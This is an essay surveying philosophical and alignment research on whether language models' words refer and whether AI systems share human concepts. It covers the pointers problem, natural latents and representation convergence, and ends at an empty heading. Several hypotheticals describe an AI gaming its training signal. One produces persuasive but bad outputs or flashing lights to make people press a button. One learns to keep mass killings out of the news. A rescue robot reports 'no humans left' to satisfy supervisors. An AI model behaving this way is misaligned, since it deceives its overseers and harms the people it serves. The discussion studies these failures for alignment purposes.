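In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system cannot learn meaning from linguistic form (the marks or sounds of a language) alone. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch retells their story of a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. The octopus comes to use the word "coconut" exactly as they do. But it has never been on land and cannot connect the word with coconuts, so Bender and Koller conclude that it does not know what the word means.

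Stevan Harnad raised a similar worry in 1990 about earlier AI programs. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe his thought experiment, in which a system that knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more characters. The system lacks grounding, the connection between its symbols and the things they are about.

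Leading models now learn from images as well as text, so "form alone" no longer describes them, but this doesn't settle whether their words refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of grounding at issue. It is also unclear what a system that detects humans represents, even though it has a camera.

### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a language model's words refer to anything. This differs from Bender and Koller's question about what a model can learn, because a model's words might refer to something even if the model never learns what that is.

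Suppose that ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that Luke, a friend taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants have not said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved that result. Luke may have read nothing else about Peano, in which case his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. He still refers to Peano, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano along the kind of chain that Kripke described.

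A language model could read the same sentence and repeat it, and like Luke, it has never met Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that it is a mistake to dismiss a model's words just because the model receives only strings of symbols. People have used those strings to refer to things, and this history can give the strings a reference whether or not the model knows about it. The question is then whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to settle this, but they compare the model to Izzy, an imagined person who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and has learned to exchange messages through a screen that responds to his brainwaves. Izzy is at least as cut off from the world as a language model, yet most people would presumably accept that he refers to Peano when he writes about him.

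The word "human" also has a history of this kind, since the people who wrote the training texts were mostly using it to write about people. The main obstacle to models inheriting its reference is Kripke's requirement that a speaker intend to use a name as the previous speaker did. Mandelkern and Linzen think the kind of implicit intention we credit to small children would be enough, but they leave open whether models have it.

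### Training in place of an intention

Koch argues that language models can inherit reference without the intention Kripke required, which is to use a name for the same thing as the speaker it was learned from. He assumes that models have no mental states at all, which makes his task harder. Kripke's requirement was meant to exclude cases such as naming a pet aardvark "Napoleon", where the speaker takes a name they have heard and gives it a new reference. Once people have learned a name, they mostly use it automatically, and it keeps its reference as long as they don't decide to use it differently. Something must ensure that their use continues the earlier one only when they first pick up the name. An intention does this in people, and Koch argues that training does it in a language model, because developers build the model to use words just as its training texts use them.

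This is plausible for the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word of human texts. But developers then train it further, using people's ratings and rewards for completing tasks. Koch acknowledges that developers could train a system to depart from human usage. They might also do so by accident. If they rewarded a robot for writing "no humans left" whenever this satisfied its supervisors, it would stop using "humans" as the texts do. Koch's mechanism would then no longer guarantee that the robot's word refers to humans.

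Koch applies his argument only to proper names and to what the philosopher Christian Nimtz calls paradigm terms. A paradigm term applies to whatever is of the same kind as certain samples. "Water", "gold" and "tiger" are examples, and Koch thinks words for social kinds, such as "money", are too. If "human" names a species, it is a paradigm term, and a model's word would cover embryos and patients in a coma but not emulated brains. If the designers mean any being whose interests count, the argument works only if such beings form a reasonably objective type, and people who disagree about emulated brains may also disagree about whether they do. It is doubtful that everything people call harm is of one type, so a model might inherit the reference of "human being" in Asimov's First Law but not of "harm".

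A model's words cannot inherit a more definite reference than they had in its sources. Some writers in its training data use "human" for a species, and others use it for anyone with a claim to moral concern. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make the reference of its words very indeterminate. They add that this is also true of people, on a smaller scale.

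### A chatbot with a job to do

Mandelkern and Linzen also mention the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who argued in 2021 that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for bare language models, because the two have different functions. GPT-3's function was to continue a text in a likely way, which required it to represent words. A medical chatbot's function is to find out what is wrong with a patient. It has to keep track of the patient's rash, temperature and travels to do this well, so it plausibly has internal states that represent them, even if it learns about them only through text.

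Language then lets the chatbot share people's concepts. It has never had a headache, but it can keep track of headaches by relying on people who report them, much as someone who can't recognise a bird's call can rely on a friend who can. It can also accept correction. If it called a felt-tip mark on a patient's skin a tattoo, and the patient explained that this is not what the word means, a well-designed chatbot would stop calling such marks tattoos. For Butlin, the clearest test of whether a system defers to experts is whether it would change its use of a word to follow theirs.

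By this standard, most AI systems that people now use belong in the same category as the chatbot. Developers train them to repair software, find information and carry out long tasks, and succeeding at these takes more than producing likely text. Wheeler's view that the intentions of a chatbot's makers give its sentences meaning implies much the same conclusion.

### Which bat is in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree that a speaker can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. But they think the speaker needs certain intentions to do so, and that language models lack these intentions.

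Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their argument with ambiguous words. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually a piece of sports equipment, also called a bat. Most people would judge her statement false because she meant the animal. Her intention determines what the word means on this occasion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. Any string of marks could belong to many possible languages, they argue, so something about the speaker has to determine which one she is using.

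Sita refers to the animal if she has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and her concept of the animal explains why she spoke. She doesn't need a conscious intention. If Luke later named his aardvark Peano, he would need a second concept to go with the name, and whichever concept led him to speak would determine whom he was talking about.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have nothing similar. Models process tokens, which are often fragments of words. On their account, a model also encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. They doubt that anything inside the network could represent its inputs as language, since the same type of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans.

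The claim about "bat" is true only of the start of the computation. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, starts with one list of numbers for a word and repeatedly adjusts it to reflect the surrounding text. The numbers for "bat" in a sentence about caves soon differ from those in a sentence about cricket, and the difference affects what the model writes next. This looks quite similar to Sita's two concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that numbers are open to many interpretations, but so is the firing of neurons.

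Baggio and Murphy also object that language models process tokens, which can be fragments of words. One of OpenAI's tokenisers splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and they doubt that such fragments have the kind of history that could give them a reference. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) provide an answer in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* A photocopier responds to ink and not to words, but the name "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page still refers to Shakespeare. Whether a machine's output refers depends on whether the machine reliably turns words into words, however it does so.

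If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, people only pretend that a model's outputs mean something, by reading them as if a competent speaker had written them. They call this "ersatz" meaning and think the pretence is often worthwhile because readers learn true things from it. So the robot's supervisors would still have good reason to read "no humans left on the second floor" as a statement about humans.

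### Whether words refer at all

Baggio and Murphy object more generally that people, not words, refer to things. As internalists, they hold that meaning depends on what goes on in a speaker's mind. In their view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader exactly the same data, and she treats them differently because she believes Luke was trying to tell her something.

They accept that chains of use may work for names and a few other kinds of word. But it is hard to find anything in the world that the chain for "democracy" or "love" leads back to, and "here" and "us" depend on where the speaker is and whom the speaker has in mind. A language model on a server has no obvious "here", though a rescue robot has a location and could use the word in its messages to pick out a place.

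To show that histories are irrelevant to reference, they imagine a model that learns only from photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences, and that becomes as fluent and accurate as one trained on Wikipedia. They think it obvious that such a model would tell us nothing about reference. An externalist can agree, because nobody ever used the ants' "Peano" to refer to Peano, whereas Wikipedia's writers did. The example therefore does little to decide between the two views.

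"Human" seems to fall between their easy and hard cases. It resembles "water" as the name of a species, but is closer to "democracy" when people use it to mean any being with a claim to moral concern.

### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald first defend the idea that a language model is a tool for passing on what people have written, like a library or a photocopier. The words on a photocopy refer because the author's words did, even if the page was copied by accident. They argue that a model's new sentences can borrow their meaning too, because the model takes its words from human texts, and its sentences make sense because those texts do. A model trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish. But models also invent words, which they can't have taken from human texts.

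Lederman and Mahowald then asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably nobody had called him that before, and if nobody had, the model cannot have inherited the reference. They call this the novel reference problem. The problem would be even harder if a model drew a new picture out of typed characters and named its parts, because neither the picture nor the names would have existed before.

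A rescue robot would often invent names. Suppose it labels a woman under the rubble "Survivor 7" and tells the ambulance crew that Survivor 7 has a broken leg. Nothing in its training text can have connected that label with her.

Perhaps the new name borrows its reference from people involved in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- **The people who rated the model's answers.** Models trained without ratings could probably do the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
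- **The model's creators.** Two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's model produced meaningful text.
- **The person who wrote the prompt.** A program that strings words together at random could produce the same request by chance.
- **The reader.** Readers can also make sense of marks that the wind has left in sand. Lederman and Mahowald still find this the most promising of the four.

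A simpler explanation is that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald do not commit themselves to this view, but they argue that anyone who gives it some credence should treat names like this as evidence that models have intentions. If models have intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument fails.

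A more modest explanation is that the model introduced the name with a description. Koch allows for this, and the words in the description could inherit their reference. But something must still connect the name to the description, and in people an intention does this.

Grindrod thinks we should judge models by theories of language rather than theories of mind. He applies the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names, which distinguishes producers, roughly the people who know the bearer of a name, from consumers, who rely on the producers. Grindrod concludes that models can use names meaningfully but cannot be producers. This seems right for "Peano" but less convincing for a robot that has found Survivor 7 and is talking to her.

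### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that much of this debate runs together different kinds of grounding. They distinguish five.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | What it might mean for a robot's word "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and what it is about | The word refers to the people in the building |
| Sensorimotor | Words or concepts and perception or movement | The robot links the word to how people look and how to lift them |
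| Relational | Words and other words | The robot relates "human" to "person", "mammal" and "mannequin" |
| Communicative | The understanding of two speakers | The robot and a firefighter make sure they mean the same figure |
| Epistemic | Words and stored knowledge | The robot has information that humans need air |

They consider referential grounding the central problem and say that a system can have it without understanding anything. Their solution resembles teleosemantics. A model's internal states must carry information about the world, and a history of selection must give those states the function of carrying it. Text can provide the information indirectly, because what people write depends partly on how things are. The selection comes mainly from training on human feedback, since raters' preference for true answers favours states that track the facts.

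If the raters cannot tell a true answer from a convincing one, this solution has the same problem as the reporter in the diamond vault. Lederman and Mahowald object that models trained without raters' feedback also seem to write meaningful text. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that some of these models may achieve referential grounding in limited domains.

A robot could have some of these kinds of grounding and not others. For example, it could have a word that refers to humans without knowing how to lift one, while another robot might lift people expertly but have no word for them.

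### Referential profiles

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models may inherit a form of reference, but thinks that inheritance alone does not explain their behaviour. The history of the word "Paris" in a model's output may lead back to the French capital, but that history does not explain how the model can write about the Louvre in one conversation and about Paris, Texas, in another.

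Rhee therefore describes reference as a profile, an organised set of abilities connected with a word, such as telling the thing from others like it, drawing inferences about it, recognising when the conversation has returned to it, and accepting corrections. Rhee points out that we already judge one another by these abilities, since nobody can see what "Paris" is attached to in another speaker's mind. Models lack the perceptions and memories behind a human profile, but training on human writing could give them a numerical version of it.

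Experiments that alter a model's internal activity provide some evidence for this. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that was associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Dai and colleagues (2022) found neurons in BERT, an older model, that contributed to its expression of particular facts, and explored using them to update or erase those facts. These results also count against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a language model has no memories of places to consult.

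If reference is a profile, a system can have part of it, and designers can ask how much of the human profile for "human" a model has and what is missing. A model might answer correctly that humans need air and that a patient in a coma is still human, but give no sensible answers about emulated brains. Its profile would still be good enough for rescuing people from most fires.

A profile does not fully determine reference, since speakers on Earth and Twin Earth in 1750 had the same profile for "water" but referred to different liquids. Rhee's account supplements the appeal to a word's history, which helps to determine what the word refers to. The profile helps to explain how a speaker or a model uses the word.

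### An order to cut down the elms

Suppose a man cannot tell an elm from a beech, and someone orders him to cut down every elm in a wood. When he repeats the order, "elm" refers to elms, just as it does for Putnam. If he later reports that all the elms are down, he has said something true or false about elms, even if he has also cut down the beeches.

A language model could be in his position, because its word may refer to exactly what its designers meant even if the model sorts cases badly. A good classifier has the opposite problem, since it sorts cases correctly but it is doubtful what its category refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that total incompetence in some domain would not obviously prevent a model's words from referring. Current models are good at classifying ordinary cases that someone describes to them, so the danger of sorting badly is greatest where a robot has to judge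 by sight or meets a kind of case that people have written little about.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what successful referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. It gives designers a standard for judging whether the robot's reports are true. If the robot's "human" refers to humans, its report that everyone is out is false when a customer is still under a pile of coats, regardless of what its detector indicated or how its supervisors interpreted the report.

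But what the words refer to does not affect how the robot behaves. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on ours, and write the same replies. The case is far-fetched, because people who talk about different things would hardly write in the same patterns. But like the two image classifiers trained on humans and on androids, it illustrates how reference can differ while behaviour stays the same.

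The robot's behaviour therefore depends on its profile for "human" and on what it does when it is unsure or when someone corrects it. The man in the wood could avoid his mistake by taking a botanist with him, but his word refers to elms whether or not he does. In the same way, a model could inherit the reference of "human" and still ignore everyone who tries to correct it. Designers can test whether the robot accepts correction by telling it that there is a person under the coats and seeing whether it goes back. If it does, the customer gets out even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the robot's words mean nothing.

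## Whether humans and AI systems come to share concepts

When a supervisor tells the robot that someone is under the coats, neither can see the person. The supervisor has inferred that someone is there and wants that person to be safe, whatever the robot's camera shows. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks most of what people value is like this, because they care about things in their model of the world, such as other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. Someone therefore has to specify what those things correspond to in the AI's model, or in reality. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem.

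### Caring about ghosts

A latent variable is a quantity in an agent's model that the agent infers rather than observes directly, such as whether there is a person behind a door or whether someone who smiles is happy. Wentworth represents a human as an idealised agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility depends mostly on latent variables. The agent has to act on its estimates of these variables, but it wants their actual values to be good. For example, someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, and never find out whether he is.

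An AI that served only people's estimates could go badly wrong. Wentworth imagines one that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. People rank such a world low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but otherwise they do not notice the genocide. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

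The AI should therefore aim at what people value, not at their impression of it. But suppose someone values the happiness of ghosts. If the AI uses this person's model of the world, it will make bad predictions, because that model includes ghosts. If it uses a better model, that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a ghost. Designers cannot avoid this problem by building a more accurate AI, since the mistake is in the human's model.

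Watching how people behave would not settle what they value either. Their choices depend on their estimates, and don't show how much they value the happiness of people those choices never affect. Designers could ask people to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures, but people cannot predict all the effects of those actions. Some actions may not fit into their model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a medieval physician's model.

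Wentworth took the problem's name from Abram Demski, who thinks designers should not impose a general rule for matching one model to another. People have often valued things that turned out not to exist, such as ghosts, and revised their ideas afterwards. Demski thinks the AI should learn how people would want it to handle such cases. This seems right about ghosts, but it adds another latent variable, because nobody can directly observe what people would endorse on reflection.

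### Natural latents

Wentworth is optimistic that many latent variables correspond to something in the world. He expects that a group of people who had split off from the rest of humanity long ago and lived among trees would still have developed a word for "tree". Children also learn words from a handful of examples, far too few to rule out all the other concepts that fit, so they must already have had a short list of candidates. Yudkowsky would call this inductive bias, and Wentworth hopes that an AI that learns about the same world will have much the same list.

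Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one mind can be sure that another has the information the first mind's concept requires. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X1 and X2. They make the same predictions but may explain the observations with different latent variables.

A latent variable M mediates between X1 and X2 if, for anyone who knows M, neither observation provides any further information about the other:

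P(X1, X2 | M) = P(X1 | M) × P(X2 | M).

The unknown bias of a die mediates between two rolls. A latent variable R is redundant if either observation, X1 or X2, is enough to work it out, meaning R = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. A bicycle's colour is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because any patch shows the colour.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Anyone can measure it from any sizeable chunk, and once they know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no information about a distant one.

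Their central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Given the mediator M, X1 and X2 are independent. A redundant variable R is a function of X1 and also a function of X2, so given M, R must be independent of itself. This is possible only if no uncertainty about R remains once M is known, so M determines R.

The translation theorem follows quickly. If Alice's and Bob's latent variables both mediate, hers is guaranteed to be a function of his, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. A natural latent is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it. Conversely, Bob could use X1 as his latent variable, since X1 trivially mediates between itself and X2, or he could use X2. For Alice's variable to be a function of his in both cases, she must be able to work it out from either observation alone, so it must be redundant. If Alice and Bob both use natural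 latents, each can work out the other's.

### Two batches of coin flips

The theorems still hold approximately when their conditions hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the central theorem with an example in which Carol has a coin whose probability of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

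The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The winning side of the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch usually has the same winner. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The winner is therefore in serious doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06. The uncertainty is then roughly one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

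The theorem's general bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which here is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Anyone who knows the coin's bias therefore has, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side won Carol's first batch.

The winning side is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate between the two batches. If Carol got 900 heads in the first batch, she should expect about 900 in the second, which she could not have predicted knowing only that heads had won. The bias comes much closer to being one, since both batches yield almost the same estimate of it.

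Wentworth and Lorell also expect many different minds to come to use natural latents. Every mediator contains the information in a natural latent, so a natural latent is the smallest mediator. A system that has to predict one thing from another with limited memory would benefit from storing the natural latent and leaving out the rest.

### Is "human" a natural latent?

The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

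1. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two observations.
2. They agree on how to divide what they observe into X1 and X2.
3. Each of them has latent variables that explain everything the two observations have in common.

Whether "human" qualifies depends on which observations we choose. Suppose X1 and X2 are two cells from the same body. The DNA in either cell is enough to identify the body as *Homo sapiens*, so the species is redundant. The species does not mediate between the cells, because they also share the genes that distinguish this person from other people. But the central theorem requires only redundancy. Any AI that can fully explain what the two cells have in common must therefore have information that determines the species, however strange its other concepts are.

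This result is impressive given how few assumptions it makes, but it does not show that the AI has a separate concept of *Homo sapiens*. It allows Bob to use an entire observation as his latent variable. The species is then a function of that variable, but Bob may never have computed the function, and it may be hard for anyone else to find.

"Looks human" also meets the condition. If X1 and X2 are photographs of the same figure from the front and from the side, either one is usually enough to show whether the figure looks human, whether it is a mannequin or a pedestrian. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the word "human" refers to being human rather than looking human. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people and AI systems would still have to work out which words go with which natural latents.

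The moral meaning of "human" is the least likely to qualify. Alice and Bob could agree on everything an emulated brain will say or do and still disagree about whether its interests count. If neither observation settles that question, the moral meaning is not redundant, and there is no guarantee that Alice and Bob share it. Even if consciousness affects behaviour in many ways that an observer could detect, they would still have to agree that interests depend on consciousness, which is a moral judgement and not a prediction.

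The assumptions can also fail for ordinary humans. An advanced AI would predict many things better than people do, but the theorem requires agreement only about the two observations in question. Agreement on the division is harder to assume. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that for almost any abstraction, one could build a system with different senses that would not form it. A robot that saw only heat might group people with large dogs, but would easily tell people from mannequins.

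### Gold, and the shape of Europe

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to choose among several concepts that all fit. He was responding to Putnam, who had argued, as Chalmers explains in *Twentieth Excursus*, that if words refer to whatever makes the speakers' overall theory true, they could refer to almost anything, because there are countless ways to reassign words to things while keeping every sentence of the theory true. Lewis replied that some properties are more eligible to be meant than others. The most eligible are the fundamental properties of physics, and other properties are more eligible the more easily we can define them in terms of those. On his view, "gold" refers to the element and not to "the element or fool's gold" partly because the element is more eligible.

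This idea, which philosophers now call reference magnetism, would help designers whose detector sometimes fires at mannequins, because "human" seems much more natural than "human or mannequin at dusk". It would help less in choosing between a species and a visible outline, since it is not obvious which is easier to define in terms of physics. Natural latents depend on how they relate particular observations, not on how close they are to physics.

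Chalmers doubts that naturalness can override what well-informed speakers would say after reflection. If it could, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and everyone would be wrong about where Europe's borders are. People take "gold" to refer to the element because they already think of gold as a single natural substance. They expect weight to be less natural than mass, and Canberra less natural still. Chalmers concludes that naturalness matters mainly because it is part of what speakers believe about a thing. He allows it a smaller independent role where speakers reason badly or have no view. For example, someone who makes mistakes in arithmetic still means addition by "plus", not an odd function that matches her mistakes.

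A bare detector has no beliefs about whether humans form a natural kind, so naturalness could fix what its category means only in the stronger way that Chalmers rejects. Designers who use "human" to mean any being whose interests count have reason to welcome that rejection. If a word always referred to the most natural candidate, their word "human" might refer to the species regardless of what they said.

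### Do networks converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Their evidence came partly from comparing vision models with language models on captioned images. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly, then checked how many of the same ten were also the closest matches in a language model's representations of the captions. The overlap grew as the models became more capable.

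More recent research has disputed how far the convergence goes. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs and gives 1 for a perfect match. Its score rises as the representations use more numbers for each input, even when they are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

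To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and counted only the similarity beyond what shuffling could produce. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between shared neighbours and capability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the distances between them or the overall arrangement.

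The agreement may not be only local, but one test of this mostly repeats the local result. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) joined all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length. More capable models increasingly shared the same links, although they agreed much less about how long the links were. However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88 per cent of the shared links connect an input to its nearest neighbour.

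Shi and colleagues also argue that Gröger's method can itself remove a trend. When researchers take the best match over all layers, the amount they subtract depends on the layers where chance similarity is highest. If chance similarity grows faster than the real score as models get larger, the correction takes more from the larger models. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues applied it at a fixed depth, the trend kept its direction in all four families they studied. LLaMA-1 contributed only three model sizes, so neither correlation is strong evidence about that family, but the reversal shows that Gröger's result could come from the method. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge globally.

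The trend in shared neighbours can also depend on how the data are processed. In the BLOOMZ family, it was 0.84 at middle depth when Shi and colleagues processed the data as Huh and colleagues had, but −0.92 when they left out a step that clips extreme values. The overlap is small, too. With 256 images, a typical vision model and language model shared about 9 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 4 per cent expected by chance. With 16,384 images, they shared 0.85 per cent, compared with 0.06 per cent by chance. This is still well above chance, and some of the fall is expected because the ten nearest of 16,384 images are much more alike than the ten nearest of 256. But models that agree this little about close neighbours may well both group people together and still differ on whether mannequins belong in the group.

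In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models with one another on 800 reasoning problems. Untrained models, with random weights, had an average CKA of 0.864, while trained models had 0.612. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared architecture and that training makes the models less alike. They did not apply Gröger's correction, so chance may have raised the CKA scores. But chance cannot explain why the untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours (59 per cent, against 44 per cent for trained models), because it would produce less than 1 per cent.

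This is a serious problem for treating a high score between two language models as a sign that both have learned about the world. It matters less when one model processes images and the other captions, because their inputs are quite different and untrained networks would presumably have little in common. Usama and Chang also found that the trained models were much more alike in the layers that process a question (0.875) than in those that lead to the answer (0.274), so two models may share a representation but use it differently.

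Landau and Keren object that no amount of similarity would show what the models represent. Two detectors that both fire at people and at mannequins seen at dusk could match perfectly, and the disjunction problem would remain unsolved. The identical networks trained on humans and on androids would also get a perfect similarity score, whatever their categories refer to. They think the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures.

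The weaker claim might be enough for designers, since similar structures would make it easier to find an AI's counterpart to a human concept. But these experiments compare AI systems with each other rather than with people, and all of the systems learned from photographs that people took or text that people wrote. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence about what a system trained on very different data would learn.

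### Concepts with no human equivalent

Cappelen and Dever describe a community where people have started to die younger and nobody knows why. Its members give an AI their medical records, along with data on weather, crime, traffic and social media. The AI finds a factor that connects some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be a known disease, or a new one that only needs a name. But it might also be something that no combination of human words describes, in which case the AI has what Cappelen and Dever call alien content.

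Wentworth and Lorell's theorem would apply if the community could already explain what the patients, the birds and the weather had in common, because its members would then have information that determined any factor redundant across the three. But they asked the AI because they had no such explanation, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover the kind of discovery that makes an AI most useful.

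This AI at least sorts things into categories, as people do. Cappelen and Dever's harder case is an AI that makes maps and is free to improve its methods. It might combine distances, dates and political relations in a single layout, until its maps no longer pick out places and describe them in any way people could follow.

Where translation is impossible, Cappelen and Dever suggest building a bridge, which means finding a human concept that can stand in for the alien one. The human concept might resemble the alien one or capture part of it, as a description captures part of what a painting shows. It might also serve a similar purpose. For example, on one view, "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, so no statement translates it exactly. But someone who hears it as "I am in pain" will understand most of what matters.

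People could also adopt the AI's concept. They might define "gloobish" as "having the feature that the AI picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy, but they would learn nothing about what the feature is. They would do better to rely on the AI as Putnam relies on experts about elms, so that "gloobish" would mean the feature itself. Cappelen and Dever are not sure this is possible, because relying on an expert may involve respecting the expert's knowledge, and an AI might not have knowledge in the relevant sense.

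They apply the same approach to Asimov's First Law. If an AI had no concept of harm, designers could look for one of its concepts whose meaning depends on facts about human flourishing, and ask what the difference between a flourishing life and a poor one does for people. The law would then use that concept as a stand-in for harm. Whether the stand-in was close enough to harm would depend on the cases the AI met.

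Cappelen and Dever call today's AI systems "fundamentally different, but not alien", because people built them to make distinctions that people find useful, such as between malignant and benign tumours. A concept of humans is one of the less likely to have alien content, since many of the tasks people give to AI involve telling humans from other things.

### Looking at the finger

An AI could have the right concept and still fail to connect it with the designers' examples. Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, imagines an AI that has built a detailed model of the world by observing it. People then show it a few examples of what they want, and it looks for what the examples have in common and tries to produce more of it. A few examples might be enough to pick out the right concept if the AI already had a short list of sensible ones.

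Steiner thinks this would fail. Many patterns would fit the examples, and the AI might divide up the world at a different level of detail from people. It might also learn that the examples are in the training set because humans chose them. An AI that aimed at "things humans would choose as examples" could succeed by producing something persuasive but bad, or flashing lights that made people press the button. Steiner compares this to looking at the finger when someone points. A detector that has learned to predict what annotators will type has the same problem.

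He looked for help in the philosophy of reference and found little he could use. Philosophers mostly ask what makes a word refer to something, whereas he wanted to know how a listener works out what a speaker is referring to, in enough detail to program it.

Steiner and Wentworth argued about this using the word "tree". Steiner asked whether an acorn, a seedling in a plastic bag, or a log without its bark is a tree. People from different cultures would disagree, and the same person might give different answers in different contexts. Wentworth replied that a concept can be precise even when its edges are not. A cluster of data points can have a mean of 3.55 and a variance of 2.08 even if nobody can say whether some points belong to it. On his view, "tree" refers to such a cluster, and we know the cluster exists because examining a few trees teaches us about the others.

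Steiner answered that Wentworth was making an assumption about people. Someone who calls a log a tree on one occasion but not another may have one concept with vague boundaries, or may be using two related concepts. An AI has to assume something about how people use words and how abstractly they think before it can match their examples to a pattern. With few examples, different assumptions can easily lead to different categories. Wentworth's target was the pattern that people's own concept would approach as they learned more, and he expected many ways of learning to converge on it because they are all applied to the same world.

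Wentworth seems to have the stronger argument for ordinary purposes. A robot that has found the cluster of living people can identify whom to carry out of a fire. But designers who worry about emulated brains are asking about a case at the edge of that cluster, and people may reach different views about such brains as they learn more about them.

Steiner also objects that there are too many natural abstractions for naturalness to pick one out. *Reply To*, a post written in response, suggests that some abstractions are more natural than others, depending on how strongly efficient learning methods favour them. That would help if people always meant the most natural candidate, but "belongs to *Homo sapiens*" is probably more natural in this sense than "has interests that count", and some designers will mean the second. The AI could find out which one its designers meant only by learning about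 them. Steiner concludes that the AI would have to reason about what people intend and how they categorise things, and that its designers would have to understand this reasoning well enough to connect it to the AI's motivation before they switched it on.

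## Whether a classifier holds up in new cases and under optimisation

Steiner and Wentworth argued about cases at the edge of a concept. How much these cases matter depends on how a system comes across them. A rescue robot meets whoever is in the building, so it sees odd cases about as often as they occur in the world. But suppose a system generates millions of designs for a figure and keeps the one its classifier scores as most human. It will come across odd cases far more often, because a design that fools the classifier gets a high score. So a test result that is good evidence that the robot will agree with its designers could be poor evidence that the design system will.

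### Shortcuts

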